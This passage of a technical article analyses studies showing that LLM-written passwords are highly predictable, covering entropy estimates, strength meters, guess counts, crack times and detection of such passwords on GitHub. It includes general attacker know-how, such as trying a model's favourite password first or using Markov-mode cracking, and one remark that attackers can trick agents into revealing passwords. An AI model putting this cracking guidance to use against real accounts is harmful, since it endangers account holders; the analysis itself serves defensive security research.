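Putting all unlisted tokens in one bucket lowers the estimate by exactly the probability of the bucket times the entropy of the choice inside it. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which uses the same formula to look for errors in text that GPT models have read from images, describes the result as a lower bound. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) bounds the missing entropy by assuming that the rest of the probability is spread evenly over the remaining tokens. With 65 remaining characters, each percentage point of probability in the bucket lowers the estimate by at most 0.06 bits.

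For GPT-5.2's first character, the loss is at most the 1.1 bits between 2.19 and the 3.3 of an even spread. The other 19 steps are mostly more predictable. If their buckets held 2% on average, the whole password would gain at most another 2.3 bits, so 20 would become about 23. (These limits assume that only characters from the 70-character set could follow.)

Logprobs for more tokens leave less of the probability unaccounted for. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed the top 20 tokens at the time, although Irregular could get only five for GPT-5.2. In *HALT* (2026), the top 20 captured 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. *HALT* drops the rest and rescales the listed probabilities to sum to 1. For passwords, this is a worse choice than using a bucket, because it would give only about 1.8 bits for GPT-5.2's first character, even less than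 the 2.19 bits with a bucket.

The probabilities that Irregular read off also depend on the text before the password, which in GPT-5.2's reply began with a sentence about strong password options. An attacker usually doesn't know which opening came before the password. If different openings lead to different passwords, the attacker faces somewhat more entropy than the average of the sums.

Temperature can make the estimate too high or too low. The theorem holds only if the reported probabilities are the ones the software draws from. If an interface reports them before applying temperature or truncation, their sum describes a different distribution. Irregular's data show that such a mismatch could be large. The 50 GPT-5.2 passwords, collected at a temperature of 0.7, start with "v" 44 times, "m" 5 times and "V" once. That gives 0.61 bits for the first character, compared with 2.19 from the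 logprobs. Irregular doesn't state the temperature for the logprob query, so the 20-bit estimate may not apply to the passwords in its list.

The study also contains a small numerical mismatch. Irregular writes that the fifteenth character, a 2, had a probability of 99.7% and an entropy of 0.004 bits. A probability of 99.7% gives at least

$$-0.997\log_2 0.997 - 0.003\log_2 0.003 \approx 0.029 \text{ bits},$$

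about seven times as much. An entropy of 0.004 bits would fit a probability of 99.97%, so a digit may be missing. It is also possible that someone calculated $-\log_2 0.997 \approx 0.004$, the contribution of the drawn token, and labeled it as entropy. Either way the total of 20 bits changes by less than 0.03.

### Which numbers belong together

Several news reports merged the estimates for Claude and GPT-5.2, which are for passwords of different lengths. TechRadar wrote that a random 16-character password has between 98 and 120 bits of entropy. Slashdot's *LLM-Generated Passwords Look Strong but Crack in Hours, Researchers Find* (2026), which links to a story in The Register, gives the same range and puts 16-character passwords from language models at 20 to 27 bits. The estimate for Claude's 16-character passwords is 27 bits, compared with 98 for random ones, and the estimate for GPT-5.2's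 20-character passwords is 20 bits, compared with about 120. A random 16-character password from an ordinary keyboard can't reach 120 bits, because even one that draws on all 95 printable ASCII characters has only 105.

The merged range also overstates the strength of Claude's passwords relative to GPT-5.2's. Claude repeated itself far more often, which suggests that its passwords are weaker, but the position count inflates its figure to as much as 7 bits above GPT-5.2's.

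### Choosing an estimate

For an open model run on one's own hardware, the best method is to compute the full distribution at every step, after temperature and truncation, and add up the entropies. With a commercial API that reports logprobs, the same sum can use as many tokens as the API will list, plus a bucket that holds the remaining probability. Two results are then worth reporting, one that treats the bucket as a single outcome and one that spreads its probability evenly over the unlisted tokens, because the true value for those steps lies between them.

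In both cases the sum should be averaged over separate replies. The standard error is the standard deviation of the totals divided by the square root of the number of replies, so if the totals have a standard deviation of 4 bits, 16 replies give a standard error of 1 bit. Twenty or thirty replies should usually be plenty, and the spread among them will show whether more are needed.

Without log probabilities from the model, no single estimate of the entropy is reliable. Counting how often each character appears at each position gives an upper limit, and 200 passwords are enough to reduce its sampling error to around half a bit. Conditioning on the previous character gives a tighter limit but needs more data, because there are many more pairs of characters than characters. Several hundred passwords would be a sensible minimum.

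The whole-string count works only when the model repeats itself so much that few strings appear just once. In Claude's list, 52% appear just once, so the count gives only a lower limit on the entropy. The sample has to grow until that share falls to a few percent, which would take several million requests for a model with as many as a million equally likely passwords (20 bits). The first repeat appears much sooner, on average after about 1,300 requests at 20 bits and 14,500 at 27 bits, and earlier if some passwords are more likely than others.

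## From entropy to guesses, and why strength meters are fooled

KeePass rates Claude's most common password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, at about 100 bits, and Irregular's position count gives 27 bits for Claude's passwords in general. Neither figure gives the number of guesses an attacker needs. Under the study's conditions, a single guess of that password succeeds 36% of the time.

### How a meter scores a password

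The simplest strength formula multiplies a password's length by the bits in one random character, which gives 98 bits here. Wheeler (2012), in a blog post introducing the strength meter *zxcvbn*, points out that the formula is accurate only for people who pick characters at random. Most people don't, so better meters also look for common human habits.

KeePass' *QualityEstimation.cs*, the code behind its quality display, searches for popular passwords (including versions with 4 in place of a), repeated stretches, numbers of three or more digits, and characters at equal steps, such as aceg. A matching stretch usually adds fewer bits to the estimate than its characters would if counted separately. The code compares different ways of dividing the password into matches and single characters, and keeps the lowest total.

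If no part of Claude's password is on the popular list, nothing matches and all 16 characters count singly. KeePass charges $\log_2 26 \approx 4.70$ bits for a letter, 3.32 for a digit and 5.04 for one of 33 symbols. It adds a separate charge for the sequence of character types, which for four equally common types is 2 bits per character. The password has four characters of each type, so the total is

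$$4\,(4.70 + 4.70 + 3.32 + 5.04) + 16 \times 2 \approx 71 + 32 = 103 \text{ bits},$$

which the code rounds up to 104.

KeePass overstates the password's strength by counting 32 bits for the sequence of character types. It calculates them from how often each type occurs and ignores the order, so a fixed cycle of upper case, digit, symbol and lower case gets as many bits as a random shuffle of the same types. An attacker who knows the cycle doesn't have to guess the types of the characters in it.

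KeePass also gives less credit for repeated characters. Two Gs together would add about 4.7 bits, the same as one. Claude's passwords never repeat a character and often mix the four types evenly, and both raise the score. By a rough calculation, a random 16-character password from the 70-character set would score only about 94 bits on average, because it usually has an uneven mix and a repeat or two. The meter therefore tends to score Claude's favorite password higher than a random one.

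Wheeler's *zxcvbn*, Dropbox's open-source meter, directly estimates how many guesses a password would take. It recognizes 30,000 common passwords, as well as names, English words, dates, keyboard runs such as qwertyuiop and the usual character substitutions. It counts the rest as brute force, with each character multiplying the number of guesses by a cautious 10. Claude's password contains no obvious pattern of these kinds, so the estimate is about $10^{16}$ guesses, or 53 bits. That is half of KeePass's figure, but still enough for the top score of 4, which requires only $10^{10}$ guesses.

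Developers can give zxcvbn an extra list of words to check for. If that list included the password Claude generates most often, that password's score would drop to the lowest level, but the list would miss the passwords other setups generate most often.

A strength meter receives only a string and has to infer how it was produced. Bonneau's *The science of guessing*, a statistical study of almost 70 million Yahoo passwords, notes that it is mathematically incorrect to speak of the entropy of a single password, because entropy is a property of a whole distribution. The correct measure for a single password is its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the process produces it. The surprisal of `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` is 98 bits if a uniform generator wrote it, but 1.47 bits if Claude wrote it under Irregular's conditions. A meter must give it the same score in both cases because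 the characters are identical.

A password can also look much less random than Claude's and be far harder to guess. *Generating 56-bit passwords using Markov Models (and Charles Dickens)* (Clements, 2015) describes a program that turns 56 random bits into imitation Dickens, such as `The cusay is wither?" t`. Every sequence of 56 bits produces a different password, so all $2^{56}$ passwords are equally likely. An attacker who has the program and a copy of *A Tale of Two Cities* still can't do better than trying them one by one.

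Clements also mentions an older generator that failed for much the same reason as chatbots do. In 1993 NIST adopted a scheme for making pronounceable passwords from random syllables. A year later Ganesan and Davies showed that it produced some passwords more often than others, so an attacker could guess the more common ones first.

### Why 27 bits does not mean 2^27 guesses

Irregular converts bits to guesses by raising 2 to the number of bits, so 20 bits become about a million guesses. This works if all passwords are equally likely. The attacker then has a list of $2^{20}$ candidates and on average finds the password halfway down. The conversion doesn't work for Claude's passwords because they are very far from equally likely.

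Bonneau explains that Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find a password if each question can be about a whole set of passwords, such as "Does it start with G?" Guessing at a login page is a different kind of search, because each attempt tests only one complete password.

Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, works out what entropy does imply about guesses of that kind. The best strategy is to try passwords in order of decreasing probability. If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th candidate, the average number of guesses is

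$$E[G] = \sum_i i \cdot p_i .$$

Massey proves that for an entropy of at least 2 bits

$$E[G] \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\, 2^{H} + 1 .$$

At 27 bits, the average is therefore at least 33.6 million guesses. Entropy gives no useful upper limit on the average. Suppose one password has a probability of 99.9% and two billion others share the remaining 0.1% equally. The entropy is only 0.04 bits, yet the average is about a million guesses, because one time in a thousand the attacker has to try about a billion candidates.

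The average can also be high when the first guess is very good. Take a generator that produces one password with probability 0.36, like Claude's favorite, and otherwise picks evenly from $N$ others. Its entropy is

$$-0.36\log_2 0.36 - 0.64\log_2 0.64 + 0.64\log_2 N \approx 0.94 + 0.64\log_2 N .$$

This equals 27 bits when $N \approx 2^{40.7}$, or 1.8 trillion. Compare it with a generator that picks evenly from $2^{27}$ passwords:

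| | $2^{27}$ equally likely passwords | One at 36%, the rest spread over $2^{40.7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 27 bits | 27 bits |
| Min-entropy | 27 bits | 1.47 bits |
| Success with one guess | 1 in 134 million | 36% |
| Success within $2^{27}$ guesses | 100% | 36.005% |
| Average guesses | 67 million | 577 billion |

For the second generator, $2^{27}$ guesses can be too high or too low an estimate, depending on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants into any one of many accounts does best to make one guess at each. One who must get into a particular account will probably need hundreds of billions of guesses. The example is artificial, since Claude's less common passwords also resemble each other and the true entropy of the list is more likely 5 to 13 bits. But it shows why even a perfectly accurate entropy figure isn't enough to determine how guessable the passwords are.

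The average number of guesses is also a poor guide because real attackers give up. Bonneau's example is the gaming site RockYou, which leaked the passwords of 32 million users in 2009. Just over twenty of those users seem to have had random 128-bit strings as passwords, and these alone push the site's average above $2^{106}$ guesses. This figure is absurd as a measure of the site's security, since an attacker would skip those accounts.

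Bonneau proposes measuring partial success instead. One such measure is the share of accounts an attacker breaks with a fixed number of guesses at each, and another is the number of guesses needed to break a given share. In Irregular's Claude list, one guess covers 36% of the passwords, and four guesses cover 48%. (The 48% is probably a little optimistic, because the second, third and fourth guesses are strings that happened to come up twice in this sample.)

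The number of guesses needed to reach half of the accounts depends on passwords the sample doesn't contain. If those four strings really have a combined probability of 48% and the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 others, the attacker needs 43 guesses. With a million others, the attacker needs about 38,500.

These measures allow a comparison with passwords that people choose. Bonneau estimates that the Yahoo passwords offer less than 10 bits of security against an attacker who makes a few online guesses at each account, which is no better than a uniform choice from about 1,000 passwords. For Claude, suppose an attacker makes ten guesses per account and only the favorite ever works. The attacker then succeeds 36% of the time, the same rate as against a uniform choice from 28 passwords, or 4.8 bits. If the favorite's share is 24%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the figure is still only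 5.4 bits. Claude's complicated-looking passwords therefore did worse than ordinary people's against a few well-chosen guesses, provided the attacker knows that Claude wrote them.

NIST's standard for hardware that produces random bits, SP 800-90B, estimates min-entropy cautiously. *On the Efficient Estimation of Min-Entropy* (2020) describes the standard's method for independent outputs, which uses only the frequency of the most common value. The standard replaces the observed share with the upper end of a 99% confidence interval. For 18 out of 50 this is 54%, so the min-entropy would be 0.9 bits rather than 1.47. The standard requires a million samples, so this isn't a proper certification test, but a cautious person should plan for the lower number.

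The min-entropy is much less certain for the other two models. GitGuardian found no repeats among its 200 passwords from GPT-5.2. If any password had a probability above about 2.4%, it would very likely have appeared at least twice, so the min-entropy in that setup is probably at least 5.4 bits. By the same reasoning, Irregular's 50 different Gemini passwords only show that the min-entropy is probably at least about 3.4 bits.

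### From guesses to time

Websites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes can test guesses offline, on their own computers, at a speed that depends on the hash function. Without the hashes, the attacker has to guess through the login page, within whatever limits the website sets.

Dropbox lists a rough rate for each situation. The slowest, 100 guesses per hour, is for a login page that limits attempts, and 10 per second is for one that doesn't. Offline, it assumes 10,000 guesses per second against a deliberately slow hash and 10 billion per second against a fast one. The last figure is a ballpark within a range from one billion to one trillion. The times below are for working through all the guesses in the first column:

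| Guesses | 100 per hour | 10 per second | 10,000 per second | 10 billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 26 minutes | 4 seconds | 4 milliseconds | Instant |
| $2^{20}$ | 1.2 years | 29 hours | 1.7 minutes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| $2^{27}$ | 153 years | 155 days | 3.7 hours | 13 milliseconds |
| $10^{16}$ | 11 billion years | 32 million years | 32,000 years | 12 days |

In a footnote, Irregular assumes a simple hash and ignores slow hashes and limits on login attempts. That corresponds to the last column, where $2^{27}$ guesses take much less time than the "seconds" in its article. A reader who misses the footnote might think an attacker could get past a login page that quickly, but guessing a password with 27 bits of uniform randomness there would take decades.

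The footnote also affects the contrast with strength meters. Irregular quotes zxcvbn's estimate that Claude's password would take "centuries" to crack, but that estimate applies to the slow hash. With the fast hash, the same $10^{16}$ guesses take 12 days. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 12 days against 13 milliseconds, which is still a factor of 75 million.

The greater danger is that an attacker will start with the password Claude generates most often, and none of this makes much difference there. A slow hash delays one guess by a fraction of a second, and a login page has to allow a first attempt. The protections that Irregular leaves out would, however, defeat a search through $2^{27}$ candidates at a login page, so the footnote makes the 27-bit figure look more alarming than it should.

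### What an attacker has to know

These success rates assume that the attacker knows which model wrote the password. Security researchers often build such assumptions into how they measure password strength. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) define guessability as the number of guesses a particular algorithm would need with particular training data. The training data can matter a great deal. Bonneau cites a study that re-examined a set of MySpace passwords and cracked them about a hundred times more efficiently just by using a better word list. A guessing program trained on human passwords would probably try `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` extremely late, while one trained on Claude's output would try it first.

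An offline attacker loses little time by not knowing which model wrote a password. Someone with a list of likely passwords for each of GitGuardian's 40 models could try every list, which multiplies the work by at most 40. Against a fast hash, making $2^{27}$ guesses for each model would take about half a second in total, compared with 13 milliseconds for a single model. The attacker doesn't need to know that a model was involved either, since they can add the lists to the dictionaries of human passwords that cracking programs already use.

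Not knowing whether a model wrote the password matters much more at a login page that allows only a few attempts. Each guess at a Claude password leaves one fewer for common human passwords, and for most accounts it would be wasted, so the attacker needs some reason to suspect a model. Irregular suggests that if a particular AI system appears to have written a company's software, it may have written the company's passwords too. A single leaked password could also help, because it might reveal which model set up the rest of the system.

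Turning the patterns into guesses is fairly easy. The Markov chains that GitGuardian used to tell models apart can also generate likely passwords, roughly in order of probability. GitGuardian notes that common cracking tools already have a Markov mode, and expects it to be far more efficient than brute force.

But GitGuardian doesn't report how many new passwords the method would find within a given number of guesses. In its sample output for Claude Opus 4.6, the first few guesses are 23 characters long and use some characters twice, while the Claude passwords in Irregular's list have at most 16 characters and never repeat one. A chain that picks each character based only on the previous one can't enforce a rule about the whole password. A real attacker could do better, perhaps just by asking the model for a few thousand passwords and trying the most frequent first.

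*Vibetell*, a free tool for recognizing model-written passwords, is too optimistic about a simpler attack. *vibetell*'s website claims that an attacker could run a mask attack, which tries every string with a given order of character types, and finish in "mere hours." With the 70-character set and Claude's usual order, a 16-character mask still leaves

$$(26 \times 10 \times 8 \times 26)^4 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{18}$$

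candidates, which would take 27 years at 10 billion guesses per second. To finish in hours, the attacker would also have to restrict each position to the few characters that the model tends to put there.

### Finding such passwords on GitHub

Security teams can use the same regularities to find model-written passwords in their own systems. GitGuardian's chains identified the model behind a password 55% of the time and the provider 65% of the time, compared with 2.5% and 9% for blind guessing among 40 models and 11 providers. GitGuardian also built a combined chain from all the models' passwords. By that chain's measure, a model's password was on average about half as surprising as a random or ordinary one.

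*Vibetell* instead checks how often two neighboring characters have the same type. About 28% of neighboring pairs do in random passwords, but only 0.9% do in model-written ones. The tool also checks for the particular letters, digits and symbols that models favor. It can be used without knowing which model wrote a password, and it flagged 97.5% of 752 passwords from 18 models that weren't used to build it.

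That success rate counts both of the tool's verdicts, "likely" and "possible." The tool's website advertises fewer than 1 false alarm in 100,000 random passwords, but only for "likely." For "possible," the rate is about 9 in 1,000 at 16 characters. This is close to the rate expected by chance, since roughly 0.8% of random 16-character passwords have no two adjacent characters of the same type. At these rates, a search through a million random 16-character passwords would produce about 9,000 false alarms for "possible" and fewer than 10 for "likely."

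GitGuardian ran such a search on 34 million passwords it had seen on GitHub, the code-sharing site, between November 2025 and March 2026. It set strict thresholds for the model, provider and combined chains and classified 28,000 passwords as model-written, or about 1 in 1,200. Using the chains, it attributed 7,951 of them to Anthropic's models, 6,643 to Qwen models and 3,184 to Google's. New ones appeared steadily, at about 1,500 a week.

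The true number could be higher than 28,000. GitGuardian left out xAI's models because they often write passwords that look human, such as `SecureKey789!`, and strict thresholds will miss some passwords from other models too. The number could also be lower, because some passwords that models didn't write may have passed the filter by accident. GitGuardian doesn't give a false alarm rate, but if just 1 in 2,000 of those passwords passed, they would account for 17,000 of the 28,000.

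At least some of the matches are surely real. Of the commits (saved changes to code) with a password attributed to Anthropic, 41 list Claude as a co-author. GitGuardian also found 1,800 files for storing a program's secret settings that each contained at least one model-written secret. One of its examples is the database password `Kx9mP2vQ8nR5tY7w`. Irregular separately shows a coding agent setting a database password to `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`. Both passwords contain `9mP2v`. Two random 16-character strings of letters and digits would share any five-character stretch about once in 6 million pairs, although each firm chose its example because it looked typical.

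### How serious the risk is

Irregular warns that model-written passwords may make brute-force attacks practical again. It searched GitHub for two fragments typical of these passwords and found dozens of matches. It advises security teams to find and replace any password that a model might have written, and it expects exposure to grow as AI writes more code.

GitGuardian, which had much more data on actual use, concludes that the problem "is not widespread." It still sees a danger in individual cases, because an agent might put a predictable password into code without anyone noticing, and an attacker could guess it even if the code never leaks.

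Irregular's results mainly concern how easily a password can be guessed if a model wrote it, while GitGuardian's scan concerns how often models write passwords. An attacker's success rate depends on both. Suppose an attacker tries the password Claude generates most often on randomly chosen accounts, and Anthropic's models wrote about 0.023% of those accounts' passwords, the same share as in the GitHub scan. Even if 36% of the passwords those models wrote were that one, the guess would work on only about one in 12,000 accounts. The rate would probably be lower, because the most common password changes with the model and the setup.

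An attacker with stolen hashes might still find it worthwhile to try guessing model-written passwords. If a million accounts used a fast hash and each needed a separate search, $2^{27}$ guesses per account would take 3.7 hours in total. If 1 in 1,200 of the accounts had a model-written password, about 820 would be at risk. With a slow hash, the same search would take over 400 years, but trying 1,000 guesses per account would take only 28 hours.

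It is unknown whether the GitHub share applies to ordinary accounts. The scan covers passwords published in code, which attackers can read instead of guessing. It doesn't include private code or passwords that people get from a chatbot and type into a website. Neither Irregular nor GitGuardian reports a break-in that relied on guessing a password written by a model.

In his post on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier writes that the poor passwords AI agents generate are a problem because these agents will be creating accounts on their own. He adds that authenticating such agents raises deeper difficulties. One reader, jm, argues that weak passwords are easy to fix, because agents can call a proper password generator. In jm's view, the real problem is that an attacker can trick an agent into revealing any password it has seen, however random.

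The rarity of model-written passwords offers little protection to someone who already has one. It keeps attackers from trying such passwords at a login page, but offline the extra guesses take almost no time. Replacing the password takes a minute.

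## Tracing the skew to training

A chatbot draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Training produces those probabilities, so the cause of the predictable passwords must lie there. Irregular argues that the cause is the basic task of every language model, which is to predict likely tokens, the opposite of choosing characters uniformly. Jang and colleagues studied a related failure, in which models asked for a random answer nearly always give the same one. They write that it is "not inherent to language modeling" and that post-training makes it worse.

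If prediction itself were the cause, any language model would write weak passwords, but if post-training causes most of the weakness, a different kind of post-training might avoid it. The evidence so far suggests that pretraining supplies some of the patterns, while post-training adds others and concentrates the probability on a few strings. But nearly all of that evidence comes from experiments with numbers, not passwords.

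### What prediction rewards

During pretraining, the model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a score called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after some passage the next token follows a distribution $q$ in the training text, and that the model predicts $p$. The average loss is

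$$-\sum_i q_i \log_2 p_i = H(q) + \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i} .$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which training can't change. The second is zero if $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows in the text, and exaggerating the most common token raises the loss.

A long list of truly random passwords would therefore teach a model to choose characters at random. With a set of 70 characters, a model that gives each one a probability of 1/70 has an average loss of 6.13 bits per character. If it gives "v" a probability of 0.463, as GPT-5.2 did, and divides the rest evenly, the loss rises to 6.92 bits. Training would then push the probabilities back toward uniform. Irregular's explanation omits this point. A model trained to predict text produces output about as predictable as that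 text, so how predictable its passwords are depends on which passwords the text contains.

Many of the passwords in the training data are probably not random. Web pages and code contain strings that somebody typed by hand as examples of strong passwords, and passwords that people actually chose. Nobody outside the AI companies can count them, because the training data is mostly secret. Still, imitation would explain some of Irregular's odder examples. A coding agent setting up a PostgreSQL database gave it the password `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`, which combines the name of the software and the word "secure" and replaces some letters with digits, as people often do. Google's image generator, asked for a note stuck to a monitor, usually copied a joke password from a web comic. In each case the model seems to have produced what people tend to write in that setting. A plain request for a password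 most resembles a page that gives an example of a strong one.

### Alternating character types

The order of character types is the clearest pattern that models share. By *vibetell*'s figures, neighboring characters share a type in about 0.9% of pairs in model-written passwords and 28% in random ones. The second figure follows from the 94 printable characters on a keyboard, which are 26 upper-case letters, 26 lower-case letters, 10 digits and 32 symbols. Two independent picks are both upper-case with probability $(26/94)^2$, and adding up the four types gives

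$$\frac{26^2 + 26^2 + 10^2 + 32^2}{94^2} = \frac{2476}{8836} \approx 0.28 .$$

Irregular's lists are at least as regular. Claude's 50 passwords contain 728 pairs of neighboring characters, and none has two characters of the same type. GPT-5.2's list also has no same-type pairs, and Gemini's has five.

Models can't have learned to switch character types so often from the passwords people use. According to *Vibetell*'s website, the longest run of a single character type is about 4 characters in passwords typed by people, about 3 in random ones and usually 1 in those from models. Human passwords contain words and years, which produce long runs, so the models depart from randomness in the opposite direction. A more likely source is people's idea of what randomness looks like. Someone making up a "random" string may feel that two digits in a row look too orderly, and switch to another character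 type.

GitGuardian found the alternation, and even some of the same substrings, in passwords from different companies' models. This points to shared training text or similar training methods rather than a quirk of one company. Autoregressive generation, which means writing one token at a time, can't be the whole explanation, though *Vibetell*'s website describes the pattern as a mark of it. By the chain rule, a model that writes one character at a time can reproduce any distribution over passwords, including the uniform one.

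Alternating character types does little by itself to weaken a password. About 0.8% of random 16-character passwords have no two adjacent characters of the same type, so a generator that picked evenly among those would lose only 7 of its 105 bits. Always using the same cycle of upper case, digit, symbol and lower case would still leave 71 bits. Claude's passwords probably have between 5 and 13 bits, and most of the loss comes from the narrow choice of characters within the pattern.

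### Repeats, sevens and zeros

Irregular suggests that Claude never repeats a character in a password because repeats look less random. Psychologists have found the same tendency in people, and West and Potts (2025) tested for it in language models in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four versions with different post-training, each in two sizes, for ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10. A truly random sequence most often has three repeats, and only about 1 in 650 has none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every post-trained version most often produced none.

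This result is the closest experimental match to the missing repeats in Claude's passwords, and it suggests that post-training caused the tendency to avoid repeats. The base model was also trained on a great deal of human text, yet it repeated numbers about as often as expected by chance.

Models also share some favorite numbers with people. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passersby for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind, as Samar Ansari recounts in the study *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. Across this and earlier surveys, 28% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that 7 seems spontaneous because people rule out the ends of the range, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a uniform random integer from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. In Irregular's lists, 48 of Claude's 50 passwords and all 50 of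 GPT-5.2's contain a 7.

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random letter, it chose G 47% of the time. Just over half of Claude's passwords start with `G7`. The shared G may be a coincidence, since the two models come from different companies and GPT-5.2, also from OpenAI, starts its passwords with "v".

None of the 150 passwords contains the digit 0, although about 30 would if they were random. A model might avoid 0 because it is at the end of the range of digits. It may also have learned from examples to leave 0 out, as people often do because it looks like the letter O. The lists aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

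### The missing asterisk

None of Claude's 50 passwords contains an asterisk. A generator picking at random from 70 characters, including the asterisk, would use it in about 10 of 50 passwords, so its absence is not chance. Irregular wonders whether the reason is that Claude writes in Markdown, a formatting language that uses asterisks to mark italic and bold text.

Gemini's passwords make the Markdown explanation doubtful. GPT-5.2, like Claude, never uses an asterisk, but Gemini, which also writes in Markdown, uses one in 43 of its 50 passwords. Claude also avoids symbols with no special role in Markdown, such as % and ?. It uses only five of the 32 keyboard symbols (`$`, `#`, `&`, `!` and `@`), so the missing asterisk needs no separate explanation.

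Markdown might still have influenced Claude's post-training in particular. One could check by asking Claude to put the password in a code block, where an asterisk doesn't affect formatting. If the passwords still contained no asterisks, the guess would be wrong.

### Base models and their tuned versions

The best way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to compare a model before and after post-training. Ansari did this for numbers with 15 pairs of open models. Each model had to choose a random integer from 1 to $N$. Ansari calculated the probability of each answer directly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the probability of answering 1 would include every answer that starts with a 1, such as 17. This method has no sampling error, so it can detect differences too small to show up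 in a few hundred sampled answers.

In all 15 pairs, the tuned model's answers were less uniform than its base model's. The table shows six of the pairs for $N = 30$, with the total variation distance from a uniform choice, the entropy of the answer and the most likely number. A uniform choice would have a distance of 0 and an entropy of 4.91 bits.

| Model | Distance, base → tuned | Entropy in bits, base → tuned | Most likely number, base → tuned |
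|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 → 0.966 | 4.83 → less than 0.01 | 5 → 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 → 0.946 | 4.71 → 0.15 | 15 → 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 → 0.623 | 4.85 → 2.70 | 25 → 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 → 0.520 | 4.87 → 3.74 | 19 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 → 0.739 | 3.94 → 2.68 | 17 → 14 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 → 0.260 | 4.82 → 4.61 | 17 → 17 |

The tuned gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google, gives 17 a probability of 0.9996, while its base model gives 17 slightly less than an even share. SmolLM2-1.7B changed far less, so the damage from tuning varies a great deal between models. Truncation has little effect here. At a temperature of 1, top-p truncation at 0.95 adds a median of 0.035 to the distance.

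Ansari's results also show that tuning makes models avoid the ends of the range more strongly and adds a new avoidance of round numbers. Base models already chose 1 and $N$ only 30% to 60% as often as other numbers, and tuned models almost never chose them. Base models chose multiples of 10 (other than the ends of the range) about as often as a uniform choice would. For tuned models, the median was at most 12% of that rate, and for numbers up to 100 it was almost zero. Kubovy and Psotka's account of human choices doesn't include this avoidance of round numbers.

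Some of the difference between the base and tuned models could come from their prompts, an unavoidable weakness in the comparison. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so Ansari gave it two worked examples and let it continue the pattern, while the tuned model received an ordinary request and the start of an answer.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change when models pick a digit from 0 to 9. The base model of OLMo3-7B gave every digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%, for an entropy of 3.27 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32. After post-training, the digit 3 had 69.4% and 7 had 15.5%, and the entropy fell to 1.46 bits. In the base model of Qwen3-8B, no two digits together had more than 27% of the probability, but after post-training two digits had 97%. Both post-trained models normally reason before they answer. Gu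 and colleagues turned this off to read the probabilities directly, so the figures may differ somewhat from what a user would see.

West and Potts tested the effect against an opponent. The model chose one of seven places to hide, and a seeker with access to the model's probabilities always searched the most likely one. If the model had chosen uniformly at random, the seeker would have won 14% of the time. It won 24.5% of the time against the base model of Llama 3.1 70B and 69% against the version that Meta tuned to follow instructions. An attacker who makes one guess at a password benefits from the same kind of skew.

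### Damage at each stage

Jang and colleagues looked at how the effect builds up during post-training. They gave models five target distributions, among them a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and an even choice from 1 to 5, and measured how far 200 separate answers fell from each target. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. (Tuning didn't hurt every task. On the 70/30 choice, Llama's error fell from 0.15 to 0.02.)

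For OLMo-2, the developers released the model after each stage of training, which allows a finer comparison:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | What the model learns from | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ordinary text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, scored automatically | 0.442 |

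The first two stages of post-training account for most of the rise, about 0.09 each. But each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so these numbers don't measure the effect a stage would have by itself.

More training does not in general cause the skew. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the ordinary Qwen2.5 and continues pretraining on trillions of tokens, mostly code. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the version tuned to follow instructions had a distance of 0.540.

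In another experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only the model's parameters. They took the difference between a tuned model's parameters and those of its base model, then added varying amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. OLMo-2 showed the same trend after fine-tuning on example answers. This is a fairly good answer to the objection about prompts, but 0.459 is lower than the 0.540 from the ordinary comparison, so the prompt's format may account for part of the larger distance.

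### Why post-training narrows the choice

One explanation for the skew is that models learn it from human preferences. In a common training method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is trained to earn a high reward from that second model without moving too far from its base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer typical, familiar text, and that this preference makes the model's answers less varied.

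To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same score for correctness. People still tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a base model considered its text more likely. As *Verbalized Sampling* shows, a reward with this bias leads to

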